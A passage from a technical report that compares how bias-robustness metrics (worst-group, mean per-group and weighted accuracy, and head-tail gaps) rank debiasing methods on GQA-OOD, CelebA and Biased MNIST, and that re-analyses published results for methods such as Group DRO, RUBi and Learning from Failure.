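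The number of biases is also unknown. A local group captures one regularity, the link between the subject of a question and its answer, but a photograph contains many other clues. Suppose that most buses in the dataset are red, but most buses photographed beside a beach are white. "White" would then be a tail answer for the colour of buses, yet a model could guess it from the sand. Its tail accuracy would rise as if it had overcome a bias, when it had only switched to another. GQA-OOD has no list of bias variables that a tester could use to check for such a switch.

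### Testing the metric itself

Kervadec and colleagues checked whether tail accuracy responds to bias by comparing models trained on the balanced and unbalanced versions of GQA. Common answers are even more dominant in the unbalanced version, so training on it should make a model more biased, and a useful metric should reflect the difference.

Training on unbalanced data lowered total accuracy by only 1.4%, but it lowered tail accuracy, measured at several values of α, by up to 25.7%. Both figures are relative, so a 1.4% drop would take a model from 50% to 49.3%, and a 25.7% drop would take one from 40% to 29.7%.

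The result is also evidence about whether models fail on rare answers because they were trained on too few examples. The balanced data are a selection from the unbalanced data, so the full unbalanced training set includes every example of a blue rose in the balanced set and possibly more, along with many more red ones. If a model trained on the full set does worse on blue roses than one trained on the balanced set, a shortage of blue examples is an unlikely cause, and the surplus of red ones is a better explanation. The argument isn't conclusive, because if training runs for a fixed number of steps, blue roses will come up less often with the larger set.

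This is good evidence that tail accuracy falls when training answers become more lopsided, and that the fall may not show in total accuracy. It is weaker evidence about what causes any single tail score, because a model may also do badly on the tail if it is poor at recognising small objects or unusual materials.

### Flaws in generated questions

GQA's vocabulary, which Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge is limited, has 3,097 words and 1,878 possible answers. To test how much this matters, Hudson and Manning trained a model on GQA and tested it on questions written by people. It scored 52.1%, compared with 68.3% for the same model trained on human-written questions. They consider this a good result that demonstrates the realism of GQA's questions, but the 16-point gap also shows that success on generated questions only partly carries over to human-written ones.

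Some of the official answers are also wrong or too narrow. *Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong* (2021) reports a manual check of 600 questions from GQA's balanced testdev split and traces the flaws to three main causes. GQA accepts only one answer even when another means nearly the same, some questions could refer to more than one object, and some scene graphs don't match the photograph. Ambiguous questions alone make up 2.94% of the balanced validation split. When Hudson and Manning gave 4,000 questions to human participants and collected five answers to each, the majority answer matched the official one 89.3% of the time.

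Such flaws probably affect the tail more than the head. Suppose the rose counts of 60, 25, 10 and 5 are correct, but 5% of the labels are wrong, with each error equally likely to name any of the other three colours. Three red roses would be mislabelled, one of them as "blue" on average. Mislabelled white and yellow roses would add slightly to the false "blue" labels. About 25% of the questions labelled "blue" would then have a wrong answer, compared with about 1% of those labelled "red". A model that correctly answers "red" for a rose mislabelled "blue" would lose credit on the tail.

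Near-synonyms can have the same effect. Kervadec and colleagues include "What is the man on?" among their example tail questions. The official answer is "bridge", but two of their models answered "bike" and several others "bicycle", so GQA's answer list evidently includes both words. If annotators usually wrote "bicycle", "bike" would be a rare answer, and a model that recognised the object but used the more common word would fail a tail question.

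## Choosing a score

A test on Biased MNIST or GQA-OOD gives a separate accuracy for each group of examples, and testers usually reduce these to one or two numbers. How they do this can determine which method scores best. This effect is easiest to see in CelebA's hair-colour task, because it has only four groups.

### The four groups in CelebA

CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, according to its official page, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*. Each photograph has 40 yes/no labels, such as whether the person is smiling, wears eyeglasses or has blond hair. In the hair-colour task, a network predicts whether the person is blond. The bias variable is gender, which CelebA records as male or not male.

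In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained on 162,770 of the photographs, of which 1,387 (0.85%) show blond men. Shrestha and colleagues give the share as 0.86%. The table compares the standard model with Group DRO, an explicit method that trains a network to do well on whichever group has the highest loss. The sizes of all four groups come from *ExMap* (2024), and the test accuracies come from Shrestha and colleagues.

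| Group | Training images | Share | Test images | Standard model | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 | 95.9% | 90.9% |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 | 99.3% | 91.2% |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 | 83.3% | 92.1% |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.85% | 180 | 42.8% | 80.0% |

### Mean and worst-group accuracy

Ordinary accuracy counts every image equally, so the large groups dominate it. A classifier that ignored the photograph and always answered "not blond" would be right on 85% of the training images. Two common alternatives start from the accuracy $a_g$ on each group $g$. With $G$ groups,

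$$\text{mean per-group accuracy} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} a_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g a_g .$$

The classifier that always answers "not blond" gets 50% mean per-group accuracy and 0% worst-group accuracy. The standard model gets 80.3% and 42.8%, and Group DRO gets 88.5% and 80.0%. Mean per-group accuracy is also called unbiased accuracy, and *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) uses the term group-balanced accuracy.

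A method can have a high mean and still do poorly on one group. Spectral decoupling, an implicit method that penalises large network outputs, has a mean of 88.6% on CelebA, almost the same as Group DRO's. But it correctly classifies only 73.3% of the blond men, compared with 80.0% for Group DRO. The difference is only 12 photographs out of 180, and Shrestha and colleagues trained each method only once on CelebA, so another run might reverse it.

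If a new population contains the same groups in different proportions, a model's overall accuracy can't fall below its worst-group accuracy. This guarantee is useful because ordinary accuracy can be high even when a model does terribly on one group. Sagawa and colleagues measured both accuracies on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. After one pass through the training data, a standard model had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%.

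The guarantee assumes that the examples within each group stay similar. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested cases that break this assumption by changing the make-up of the minority group. PDE, an existing debiasing method, had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method on the original data, but its performance dropped by about 34.7% after the change.

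The worst group is often the smallest, which makes its accuracy hard to measure precisely. With 180 test photographs, an accuracy of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about ±5.8 points. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under realistic changes in the data, tripled one test set to reduce the error in worst-group accuracy.

Having many groups makes the problem worse, because the lowest measured accuracy is then more likely to be low by chance. Suppose a Biased MNIST test set has 10,000 images, divided equally into 100 groups by digit and digit colour, and a model's true accuracy is 42% on every group. The lowest measured accuracy would be about 30% on average, even though no group is harder than another. If the tester divided the images by all the bias variables at once, most groups would be empty. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation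 Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) partly addresses the problem by finding the worst group for each variable separately and averaging the results.

Neither score measures how often a positive answer is correct. Based on the test sizes and accuracies in the table, the standard model labels about 130 men as blond, and 77 of them are. Group DRO finds 144 of the 180 blond men, but it also labels about 660 non-blond men as blond. The share of men labeled blond who are blond therefore falls from about 59% with the standard model to 18% with group DRO. *Change is Hard* (2023) found a similar trade-off across the representative datasets it examined, where models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct.

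### Differences between groups

For bias variable $i$, the majority/minority difference is

$$D_i = \text{accuracy on aligned images} - \text{accuracy on conflicting images}.$$

A method can have a small difference in accuracy between digits with aligned and conflicting colours because it does badly on both. Learning Not to Learn is an explicit method that tries to remove information about the bias variables from the network. When Shrestha and colleagues gave it labels for distractor shape and texture, its difference for digit colour was only 0.1 points, compared with 35.9 for the standard model, but it was hardly better than guessing, correctly naming 11.0% of the digits with aligned colours and 10.9% of those with conflicting colours.

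The difference can also reveal a failure that the mean would miss. RUBi, another explicit method, had an unbiased accuracy of 9.8% when it received labels for five of the seven variables, again close to what guessing would give. Its accuracy was 88.2% on images with an aligned distractor colour and 1.2% on the others, because the network was naming the digit almost entirely from distractor colour, one of the two variables without labels.

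Fairness researchers use the term "levelling down" for closing a gap between groups by making results worse. In experiments on CelebA, *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) strengthened a penalty on unequal treatment of men and women. The gap between them shrank, but accuracy on the worst group also fell. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that levelling down would be grossly inappropriate in medical testing, where a method could equalise diagnosis rates by missing more cases in every group.

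*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) aims to minimise the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, but this score also needs caution because a model can reduce the gap by losing accuracy on the larger groups. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) guards against this by requiring both a small gap and high worst-group accuracy.

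### The head-tail gap in GQA-OOD

Kervadec and colleagues divide the difference between head and tail accuracy by the tail accuracy:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{head accuracy} - \text{tail accuracy}}{\text{tail accuracy}} .$$

Dividing the gap by tail accuracy can change which model appears more biased when models differ in overall accuracy. A baseline that ignores the image and gives the most common training answer for the type of question scores 24.1% on the head and 17.8% on the tail, a gap of 6.3 points. BUTD, a common VQA model that uses the image, scores 49.1% and 42.1%, a gap of 7.0 points. The baseline appears slightly less biased in points, but its relative gap is 35.4%, compared with 16.6% for BUTD.

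If a model loses the same proportion of its correct answers on the head (common answers) and the tail (rare answers), the relative gap stays the same. If it loses a larger proportion on the head, the gap shrinks even though the model has become worse on both. When Kervadec and colleagues added a debiasing method called LM to BUTD, head accuracy fell to 35.9% and tail accuracy to 32.2%. The relative gap fell to 11.5% only because the proportional loss was slightly larger on the head.

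Kervadec and colleagues also measure head/tail confusion, the share of tail questions for which a model gives an answer from the head. This helps separate errors that may come from following the training frequencies, such as calling a blue rose red, from other errors, such as calling it yellow in a group where yellow is also rare. For LXMERT, the confusion is 25% at a tail threshold of α = 1.2 and 42% at α = 0.3.

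Shrestha and colleagues instead report the plain mean of head and tail accuracy on GQA-OOD. This is mean per-group accuracy with only two groups, so it can't show whether a model does well on one local group and badly on another.

### Gain over the standard model

Another option is to subtract the standard model's accuracy from the debiased model's for each group. On CelebA, Group DRO gains 37.2 points on blond men and 8.8 on blond women, but loses 5.0 on non-blond women and 8.1 on non-blond men. Shrestha and colleagues found this pattern in other methods too, and concluded that the methods shift predictions towards one class instead of learning the signal.

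Gains in points don't show how many people they affect. In the test set, the improvements are about 285 more correct answers on blond people, and the losses are about 1,100 fewer correct answers on non-blond people.

Gains over a standard model also depend on how well that model was trained. Sagawa and colleagues compared Group DRO with a standard model on CelebA under several training settings. When both models were trained for one pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% for Group DRO and 25.0% for the standard model, a gain of 63.3 points. With the best settings found for each, the accuracies were 88.9% and 47.8%, a gain of 41.1 points. Most of the change came from the standard model, since Group DRO performed almost equally well both times.

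### Weighting groups by their size

Shrestha and colleagues define a score that includes ordinary and mean per-group accuracy as special cases. If $p_g$ is the share of training examples in group $g$, the weighted accuracy is

$$A(k) = \frac{\sum_{g} p_g^{\,k}\, a_g}{\sum_{g} p_g^{\,k}} .$$

This report writes the exponent as $k$ instead of the original α because α already stands for the tail threshold in GQA-OOD. At $k = 1$, each group counts in proportion to its share of the training data. At $k = 0$, all groups count equally. At $k = -1$, a group that is ten times rarer than another counts ten times as much.

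| | k = 1 | k = 0 | k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on blond men | 0.85% | 25% | 91% |
| Standard model | 95.1% | 80.3% | 47.0% |
| Group DRO | 91.1% | 88.5% | 81.1% |

The standard model scores 4 points higher than the other model at $k = 1$ and 34 points lower at $k = -1$, although neither model has changed. The two models score the same at a $k$ of about 0.41.

Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds test set so that it contained enough birds from the rare groups. A plain average over this set would not have measured how well a model does on data like its training data, so they used the $k = 1$ weighting, which weights each group's accuracy by its share of the training data.

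A negative $k$ gives rare groups more weight, whether or not a model does badly on them. Shrestha and colleagues ran Learning from Failure on CelebA with the method's published default setting, and it got 86% on blond men but low accuracy on the other groups. If it had got 40% on each of the other three groups, it would have been wrong about most people but still scored about 82% at $k = -1$, ahead of Group DRO. Worst-group accuracy would have exposed the problem, because it would have been 40%.

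### A consistency check on Biased MNIST

The calculation that matched the published results for version 2 also works as a general check. For any bias variable in an unbiased test set,

$$\text{unbiased accuracy} \approx 0.1 \times \text{aligned accuracy} + 0.9 \times \text{conflicting accuracy}.$$

For digit colour in version 1, the standard model's accuracies of 74.6% and 38.7% combine to give an overall accuracy of 42.3%. The other six variables give between 42.1% and 42.4%, and Shrestha and colleagues report 42.0%. A larger mismatch would suggest that the test set was not balanced, somebody had copied a number wrongly, or the published accuracies used different weights.

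In the failed run of Learning Not to Learn, for example, the aligned and conflicting accuracies imply an overall accuracy of about 10.9%, but the reported unbiased accuracy is 10.0%. The network probably gave the same digit for every image. Its accuracy would then be exactly 10% with all groups weighted equally. Its accuracy over all images would be that digit's share of the test set, which can differ from 10% because the digits in MNIST aren't all equally common.

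The formula also shows that unbiased accuracy depends mostly on conflicting images. Raising accuracy on them by 10 points adds 9 points to the score, while the same improvement on aligned images adds 1.

### Matching the score to the question

| Question | Score | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How well does a model do when the bias variables no longer predict the class? | unbiased accuracy | the difference for each bias variable |
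| How low could accuracy fall if the group proportions changed? | worst-group accuracy | the number of test examples in that group |
| Does the model rely on a particular bias variable? | majority/minority difference | aligned and conflicting accuracy |
| Which groups does debiasing help or harm? | gain over the standard model per group | the standard model's accuracy on each group |
| Does a VQA model do worse on rare answers than on common ones? | relative head-tail gap | head and tail accuracy |

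As is common, *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses worst-group accuracy as its main score and also reports average accuracy. This suits a tester who doesn't know what population a model will be used on.

A tester who knows each group's share of the population can weight the group's accuracy by that share, without choosing a $k$. For example, 15% of the people in CelebA's training set are blond. If the mix of men and women within each hair colour stayed the same, Group DRO would give more correct answers than the standard model only in a population that was more than about 38% blond. Below that, the case for Group DRO depends on whether errors on blond people matter more than errors on everyone else.

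## Running debiasing methods on Biased MNIST

In a study finalized in 2022, Shrestha and colleagues tested five explicit and two implicit methods on version 1 of Biased MNIST. Learning from Failure, an implicit method, raised unbiased accuracy from the standard model's 42.0% to 56.6%. The other six methods did slightly or much worse than the standard model on average, though some of their individual results were better.

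### How the seven methods work

Group upweighting gives more weight to images from small groups. Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. Upweighting divides the loss $\ell_i$ on each image by $N_{g(i)}$, the number of training images in that image's group:

$$L = \sum_i \frac{\ell_i}{N_{g(i)}} .$$

Every group then contributes its average loss, however many images it has. If the labelled variable is digit colour, a red 1 counts 21 times as much as a green 1. A network that fits every training image has almost no loss to reweight, so the method usually needs a low learning rate or a strong penalty on large network weights.

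Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation, uses the same groups but concentrates on the one with the highest average loss $L_g$. With $\theta$ for the network's parameters, its objective is

$$\min_\theta \, \max_g \, L_g(\theta) .$$

The method keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high. It also samples images by group, so small groups appear more often than in ordinary training.

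RUBi (Reduction of Unimodal Biases) adds a second branch that predicts the answer from the bias alone. Its designers built it for VQA, where this branch sees only the question. For Biased MNIST, Shrestha and colleagues gave the branch the bias labels. If $f_d(x)$ is the main network's scores for the ten digits, $f_b(b)$ is the bias branch's scores and $\sigma$ squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1, training uses the product

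$$f_d(x) \odot \sigma(f_b(b)) ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two scores for each digit. For a green 1, the bias branch favours the correct digit, so the loss is small and the main network learns little. For a red 1, the branch favours 2, and the main network has to produce a much higher score for 1 to compensate. Images that contradict the bias therefore have more influence on what the main network learns.

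Learning Not to Learn adds a branch trained to predict the bias variable from the network's internal representation of the image. The method reverses the branch's gradient before passing it to the rest of the network, so training changes the representation to make this prediction harder. Another loss term controls how uncertain the branch's predictions are. Removing all information about the bias variable partly conflicts with the task, because if 70% of the 1s are green, a representation that identifies the 1s also reveals their likely colour.

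IRMv1 is the practical version of invariant risk minimisation, the approach of Arjovsky and colleagues. It divides the training data into environments in which the misleading correlations differ, and looks for features that support the same classifier in all of them. The method multiplies the network's outputs $\hat y$ by a number $\theta_c$, fixed at 1, and checks whether changing that number would reduce the loss $\ell^e$ in any environment $e$:

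$$\min_\theta \sum_e \ell^e(\hat y) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{\theta_c \mid \theta_c = 1}\, \ell^e(\theta_c \hat y) \right\rVert^2 .$$

The penalty, whose strength is $\lambda$, is zero when 1 is already the best multiplier in every environment.

In Arjovsky and colleagues' own experiment, each environment contained both classes, and colour was more strongly correlated with the label in one than in the other. Shrestha and colleagues used groups as environments instead. Each group contains only one digit, so colour and digit cannot be correlated within an environment, and IRMv1 has no such correlations to compare across environments. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how IRMv1 would perform with environments like those its designers used.

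Learning from Failure, the two-network method of Nam and colleagues, exaggerates the bias in its first network by using a loss that favours images the network already finds easy:

$$\frac{1 - s_y^{\gamma}}{\gamma} ,$$

where $s_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct digit. Compared with the ordinary loss, this one multiplies each image's gradient by $s_y^{\gamma}$. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the value chosen for Biased MNIST, an image with a probability of 0.9 has three times the multiplier of an image with a probability of 0.1. The second network, which gives more weight to the images that the first gets wrong, serves as the final model.

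Spectral decoupling trains a single network and adds a penalty on its outputs,

$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \hat y - c \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $c$ is a constant. It addresses a problem called gradient starvation. Once a network predicts most images confidently from one dominant feature, its loss is so low that it has little reason to learn others. The penalty discourages such confident outputs, which leaves more for the network to learn from other features.

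### The test procedure

Shrestha and colleagues used the same small convolutional network for every method. It had four layers, with a pooling step after the first to shrink the image representation. They trained it for 30 passes through the data in batches of 128 images, with p_bias at the usual 0.7 for all seven variables.

They chose the settings by grid search, trying combinations from a fixed list. They first tried three learning rates and four strengths of weight decay, the penalty on large weights, then searched the settings specific to each method. They kept the combination that did best on an unbiased validation set. To limit computation, they ran each combination once, with distractor shape as the labelled variable for the explicit methods.

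With the settings fixed, they gave each explicit method labels for one variable at a time and repeated the test for all seven. The other six variables remained just as biased, but the method had no labels for them. Each result is an average over three runs with different random seeds. Each explicit method therefore takes 21 runs, or 105 for all five, whereas an implicit method takes three because it doesn't use the labels.

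### Results with one labelled variable

The table gives the unbiased accuracy of each explicit method for each choice of labelled variable. The standard model scored 42.0%, Learning from Failure 56.6% and spectral decoupling 41.3%.

| Labelled variable | Group upweighting | Group DRO | RUBi | Learning Not to Learn | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background colour | 39.0% | 32.8% | 47.9% | 44.0% | 38.0% |
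| Digit colour | 19.4% | 22.6% | 24.0% | 40.2% | 40.9% |
| Digit position | 21.4% | 26.8% | 26.6% | 41.4% | 38.1% |
| Distractor shape | 21.5% | 25.2% | 34.5% | 44.1% | 38.3% |
| Distractor colour | 40.9% | 28.1% | 49.5% | 38.9% | 39.7% |
| Texture type | 29.3% | 24.5% | 43.1% | 41.7% | 37.5% |
| Texture colour | 39.5% | 30.4% | 46.8% | 34.3% | 38.5% |
| Average | 30.1% | 27.2% | 38.9% | 40.6% | 38.7% |

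All five averages are below 42.0%, and Shrestha and colleagues conclude that explicit methods cannot deal with multiple sources of bias. In their appendix, they also state that all explicit methods have lower unbiased accuracy than the standard model. That is true of the averages, but RUBi beat the standard model with four of the seven variables, by up to 7.5 points, and Learning Not to Learn beat it with two.

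The average is useful to a tester who doesn't know which variable to label. Someone who knows that distractor colour is a problem and can label it would care more about RUBi's 49.5% than its 38.9% average. But choosing the best of seven results after seeing the test scores would overstate what the method can do, so a tester would need some way to choose the variable in advance.

The standard model relied most on digit colour, yet RUBi, Group DRO and upweighting scored lowest when digit colour was the labelled variable. All three did best with labels for the colour of the background, the distractors or the texture. Shrestha and colleagues don't explain this pattern. Their choice of settings is unlikely to be the cause, since they tuned the methods with distractor shape labelled, and upweighting scored only 21.5% with that label.

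### Labelled and unlabelled biases

The majority/minority differences show how the explicit methods used their labels. The averages below are calculated from Shrestha and colleagues' published accuracies. These averages exclude digit position, which the network barely used.

| Method | Difference for the labelled variable | Difference for unlabelled variables |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | – | 30.4 points |
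| Group upweighting | 3.7 points | 33.7 points |
| Group DRO | 22.1 points | 33.1 points |
| RUBi | 4.6 points | 33.3 points |
| Learning Not to Learn | 14.5 points | 14.6 points |
| IRMv1 | 31.9 points | 31.8 points |
| Learning from Failure | – | 21.3 points |
| Spectral decoupling | – | 33.0 points |

Upweighting and RUBi almost eliminated the difference for the variable they had labels for, but the difference for the other variables was slightly larger than in the standard model. This would be expected if the network compensated for losing one shortcut by relying more on the others. Six variables together predict the digit in the training images almost as well as seven, so removing one bias barely weakens the combined shortcut.

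RUBi's small differences didn't always come with better accuracy. When digit colour was labelled, it correctly named 27.9% of digits with aligned colours and 23.6% of those with conflicting colours, well below the standard model in both cases. It did much better when distractor colour was labelled, scoring 53.8% on images with aligned distractor colours and 49.2% on the rest, compared with 68.9% and 39.4% for the standard model. RUBi was therefore less accurate on the aligned images but gained almost 10 points on the far more numerous conflicting ones.

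Shrestha and colleagues classify Group DRO, upweighting and RUBi as having low differences for labelled variables. The published numbers support this only loosely, since Group DRO's difference for the labelled variable was still 22.1 points, about a quarter lower than the standard model's.

Learning Not to Learn roughly halved the differences for both labelled and unlabelled variables, mostly by losing accuracy on aligned images. With distractor shape labelled, for example, its accuracy was 59.6% on digits with aligned colours, 15 points below the standard model's, and 42.6% on digits with conflicting colours, 4 points above. That gain brought its unbiased accuracy to 44.1%.

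IRMv1 barely changed the differences, possibly because its penalty was too weak. The $\lambda$ selected for Biased MNIST was 0.01, lower than any value Shrestha and colleagues list in their search. But their sampling makes the result harder to explain. For each batch, they drew 16 groups at random, with every group equally likely. In data sampled this way, the labelled variable no longer predicts the digit, so its difference should have fallen even without the penalty, as it did with upweighting.

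Spectral decoupling also performed similarly to the standard model, and here too the penalty was weak. The search selected $\lambda = 0.001$, the lowest of the six values tried, evidently because stronger penalties gave worse validation results. With this setting, the method differed little from ordinary training.

Learning from Failure is the clear exception. Its accuracy on conflicting images was 15 to 16 points higher than the standard model's for each of the six variables, and it didn't lose accuracy on aligned images. For digit colour, its accuracy was 82.6% on aligned images and 54.2% on conflicting ones, which is still a large gap of 28.4 points. The network also still misclassified more than 40% of the images in the unbiased test set.

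It may succeed because it doesn't have to treat the seven biases separately. Its first network can combine several variables, much as the standard model does, and will tend to fail on images where most of them point to a wrong digit. The second network most needs to learn from those images. An explicit method with labels for only one variable gives extra weight to every image where that variable points to a wrong digit, even if the other six all point to the correct one.

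Shrestha and colleagues recommend that researchers focus on implicit methods, partly because explicit ones performed worse in realistic settings. On Biased MNIST, only the results for Learning from Failure support this recommendation. The only other implicit method they tested did slightly worse than the standard model, and worse than the explicit method RUBi with four different labels.

### From one to seven labelled variables

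An explicit method with labels for only one bias variable cannot directly address the other six, so Shrestha and colleagues also added labels one variable at a time until the methods had all seven. Having labels for every bias would be unrealistic in practice, but this test shows whether missing labels were the only problem.

| Labelled variables | Group upweighting | Group DRO | RUBi | Learning Not to Learn | IRMv1 |
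|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: distractor shape | 21.5% | 25.2% | 34.5% | 44.1% | 38.3% |
| 2: and texture type | 16.1% | 17.4% | 27.9% | 10.0% | 34.3% |
| 3: and digit colour | 12.6% | 18.4% | 11.0% | 10.2% | 24.9% |
| 4: and background colour | 30.1% | 19.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| 5: and texture colour | 38.8% | 21.9% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 28.4% |
| 6: and distractor colour | 43.2% | 19.7% | 9.9% | 10.4% | 24.8% |
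| 7: and digit position | 44.0% | 16.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 21.8% |

They write that they added the variables in order of how much the standard model exploited them, starting with distractor shape. But in their table, digit colour had the largest difference, followed by background colour and texture type. Only digit position, which they added last, is where that rule would put it. The order determined which labels the methods had at each step, so a different order might have produced different curves.

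Four of the five methods got worse when given more labels. This is stronger evidence against them than the runs with one label, because with all seven labels no bias was hidden from them. Upweighting was the exception. It fell to 12.6% with three labels, then recovered to 44.0% with seven. The main text's statement that all explicit methods were below the standard model is wrong for upweighting with six or seven labels, and for Learning Not to Learn with one.

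The two experiments covered 65 different combinations of method and labels, eight of which had an unbiased accuracy above 42.0%. Some of these eight leads may be due to chance. The published accuracies for version 1 have no error margins. In version 2, Shrestha and colleagues ran each method five times, and the standard deviation was 0.7 points for the standard model and 1.6 for upweighting. If version 1 varied by similar amounts, upweighting's lead of 2.0 points, averaged over three runs, would be about two standard errors. RUBi's lead of 7.5 points with distractor colour labelled is much less likely to be due to chance.

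As RUBi received more labels, it relied more heavily on the usable variables that were still unlabelled. With three labels, it scored 46.8% on images with aligned distractor colours and 7.2% on the rest. With four labels, the figures were 59.4% and 4.6%, and with five they were 88.2% and 1.2%. Once distractor colour also had a label, only position was left unlabelled, and the network did no better than guessing.

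The product in RUBi's loss may explain why the method didn't come to rely on the digit's shape, though this explanation isn't from the paper. Suppose the main network gives every digit the same positive score. Multiplying these scores by the bias branch's values keeps the digits in the branch's order, so the product is right whenever the branch is. A branch given three labelled variables can be right on 84.0% of the training images, and one given all seven can be right on 98.3%, which leaves the main network little to learn. But the main network is tested without the branch, and equal scores can't distinguish one digit from another.

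Learning Not to Learn fell to chance accuracy as soon as it had two labels. Its results with four labels match those with five in every published figure, including the accuracies on aligned and conflicting images for each variable. This could happen if the networks predicted the same digit for every image in both experiments, since the test images didn't change. A representation that no longer distinguishes the digits contains very little information about variables correlated with the digit, so it satisfies the part of the loss that removes bias but makes the network useless for classifying digits.

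### Why upweighting recovered

Shrestha and colleagues don't explain why upweighting improved with more labels. The explanation below starts with the number of groups. Neither it nor the supporting calculations come from their paper.

They give the number of groups as $10^E$ for $E$ labelled variables with ten values each, but they define a group by the digit as well as the variables, so the number is $10^{E+1}$. One labelled variable creates 100 groups, and seven create 100 million, or 90 million if position has only nine values. The size of version 1's training set is unpublished. If it has 50,000 images, like version 2's, almost all of the groups for seven variables are empty, and most of the others contain a single image.

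With seven labels, the ten groups in which every variable is aligned have about 412 images each, and the 630 groups with exactly one conflicting variable have about 20 each. Together, these groups contain a third of the training images but get only about 2% of the total weight, because every group gets the same total weight regardless of its size. Most of the remaining images are alone in their groups or share them with one or two others, so their weights are similar. Upweighting with complete labels is therefore much like deleting the most aligned third of the data and training normally on the rest.

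With two labels, the weights are far more extreme. About 4,500 images conflict on both variables, which is 9% of the data, and they get 81% of the weight. A common way to express such an imbalance is the effective number of images,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} ,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of image $i$. It equals the actual number of images if all weights are the same and approaches 1 if a single image dominates. The second and third columns of the table contain calculated values, treating position as if it had ten values. The last two come from the published results, and the differences again exclude position.

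| Labels | Effective share of the images | Aligned share after weighting | Difference for labelled variables | Unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 10% | 4.4 points | 21.5% |
| 2 | 11% | 10% | 3.7 points | 16.1% |
| 3 | 15% | 25% | 10.3 points | 12.6% |
| 4 | 26% | 39% | 29.2 points | 30.1% |
| 5 | 39% | 48% | 30.9 points | 38.8% |
| 6 | 52% | 55% | 31.3 points | 43.2% |
| 7 | 63% | 59% | 29.9 points | 44.0% |

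With one or two labels, the weights remove the labelled biases completely, lowering the aligned share to 10%, which corresponds to a p_bias of 0.1. However, the network then learns mainly from a small part of the data, and the unlabelled variables stay at a p_bias of 0.7. As the number of labels grows, more groups contain only one image, and weighting by group size can no longer balance them. The effective amount of data rises again, but so does the aligned share of the labelled variables. With all seven labelled, each is still aligned in 59% of the weighted data, compared with 70% in the original.

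The published differences fit this account well. With one or two labels, upweighting nearly eliminated the differences for the labelled variables, but with four or more they returned to about 30 points. With all seven, the average was 29.9 points, compared with 30.4 for the standard model. The network therefore relied on the biases about as much as the standard model did, and was slightly more accurate on both aligned and conflicting images. Its accuracy of 44.0% doesn't show that upweighting overcomes the biases when given complete labels.

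The effective amount of data can't fully explain upweighting's accuracy. When one variable is labelled, the effective amount is the same whichever variable it is, at least among those with ten values, but accuracy ranged from 19.4% to 40.9%. The effective amount also fails to predict where accuracy is lowest, since accuracy was lower with three labels than with two.

Sparse groups cause a different problem for Group DRO. When most groups contain one image, the group with the highest loss is often the image that is hardest to classify, perhaps because the digit is badly written. Giving such images more weight does not necessarily make the network rely less on the biases. This may help explain why Group DRO scored only 16.6% with seven labels. The pattern was similar in version 2, where upweighting with all six variables labelled scored about the same as the standard model and Group DRO scored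 far lower.

A tester could check this explanation by generating more images. With a hundred times as much data, far fewer of the important groups would contain only one image, so upweighting with seven labels should balance the variables better and its differences should fall. If they stayed at 30 points, the cause would have to be something other than sparse groups.

### A bias that the network can't use

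Digit position was as strong a bias in the data as the other variables, but it had little effect on the networks. Shrestha and colleagues report majority/minority differences for position of 2.2 to 8.7 points across the methods. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, so it recognises a shape in much the same way wherever it appears. The researchers suspected that the network was unable to use position.

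To test this, they added CoordConv layers before and after the pooling step. These layers add channels containing each location's coordinates to the image representation, so a filter can respond to where something is as well as what it looks like. With the new layers, the differences for position rose to between 11.1 and 25.6 points. The training data and debiasing methods were the same, so the added position information is the most likely reason for the increase.

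A debiasing method therefore deserves no credit for a small difference if the network can't detect the bias. The problem may first appear when a tester switches to a network that can detect it. Shrestha and colleagues note that the network with coordinates performed worse than the simpler one, and suggest building networks whose structure makes misleading features harder to use.

Treating a harmless bias can also lower accuracy. The standard model hardly used position, so removing that bias could have improved accuracy very little. Yet labelling position reduced accuracy to 21.4% with upweighting, 26.6% with RUBi and 26.8% with Group DRO. All three methods gave more weight to images with unusual positions, and none had labels for the six other variables, which were hurting accuracy more.

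This gives a tester a reason to measure a standard model's differences before choosing which variables to label. A small difference suggests that labelling the variable would help little, though a large one doesn't guarantee success, as the results for digit colour showed.

### Weaker and stronger biases

When Shrestha and colleagues raised p_bias from 0.5 to 0.9, every method, including Learning from Failure, became less accurate. They plotted the results without listing the numbers, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

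This fall is unsurprising given the composition of the data. At a p_bias of 0.5, half of the training images conflict on at least four of the seven variables. The share drops to 12.6% at 0.7 and to 0.27% at 0.9, or about 135 of 50,000 images. Following the majority of the variables is most likely to give the wrong answer on these images, so a method that looks for difficult examples has very few to find at 0.9.

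Each match also becomes better evidence for a digit. A single match multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{9\,p}{1-p} ,$$

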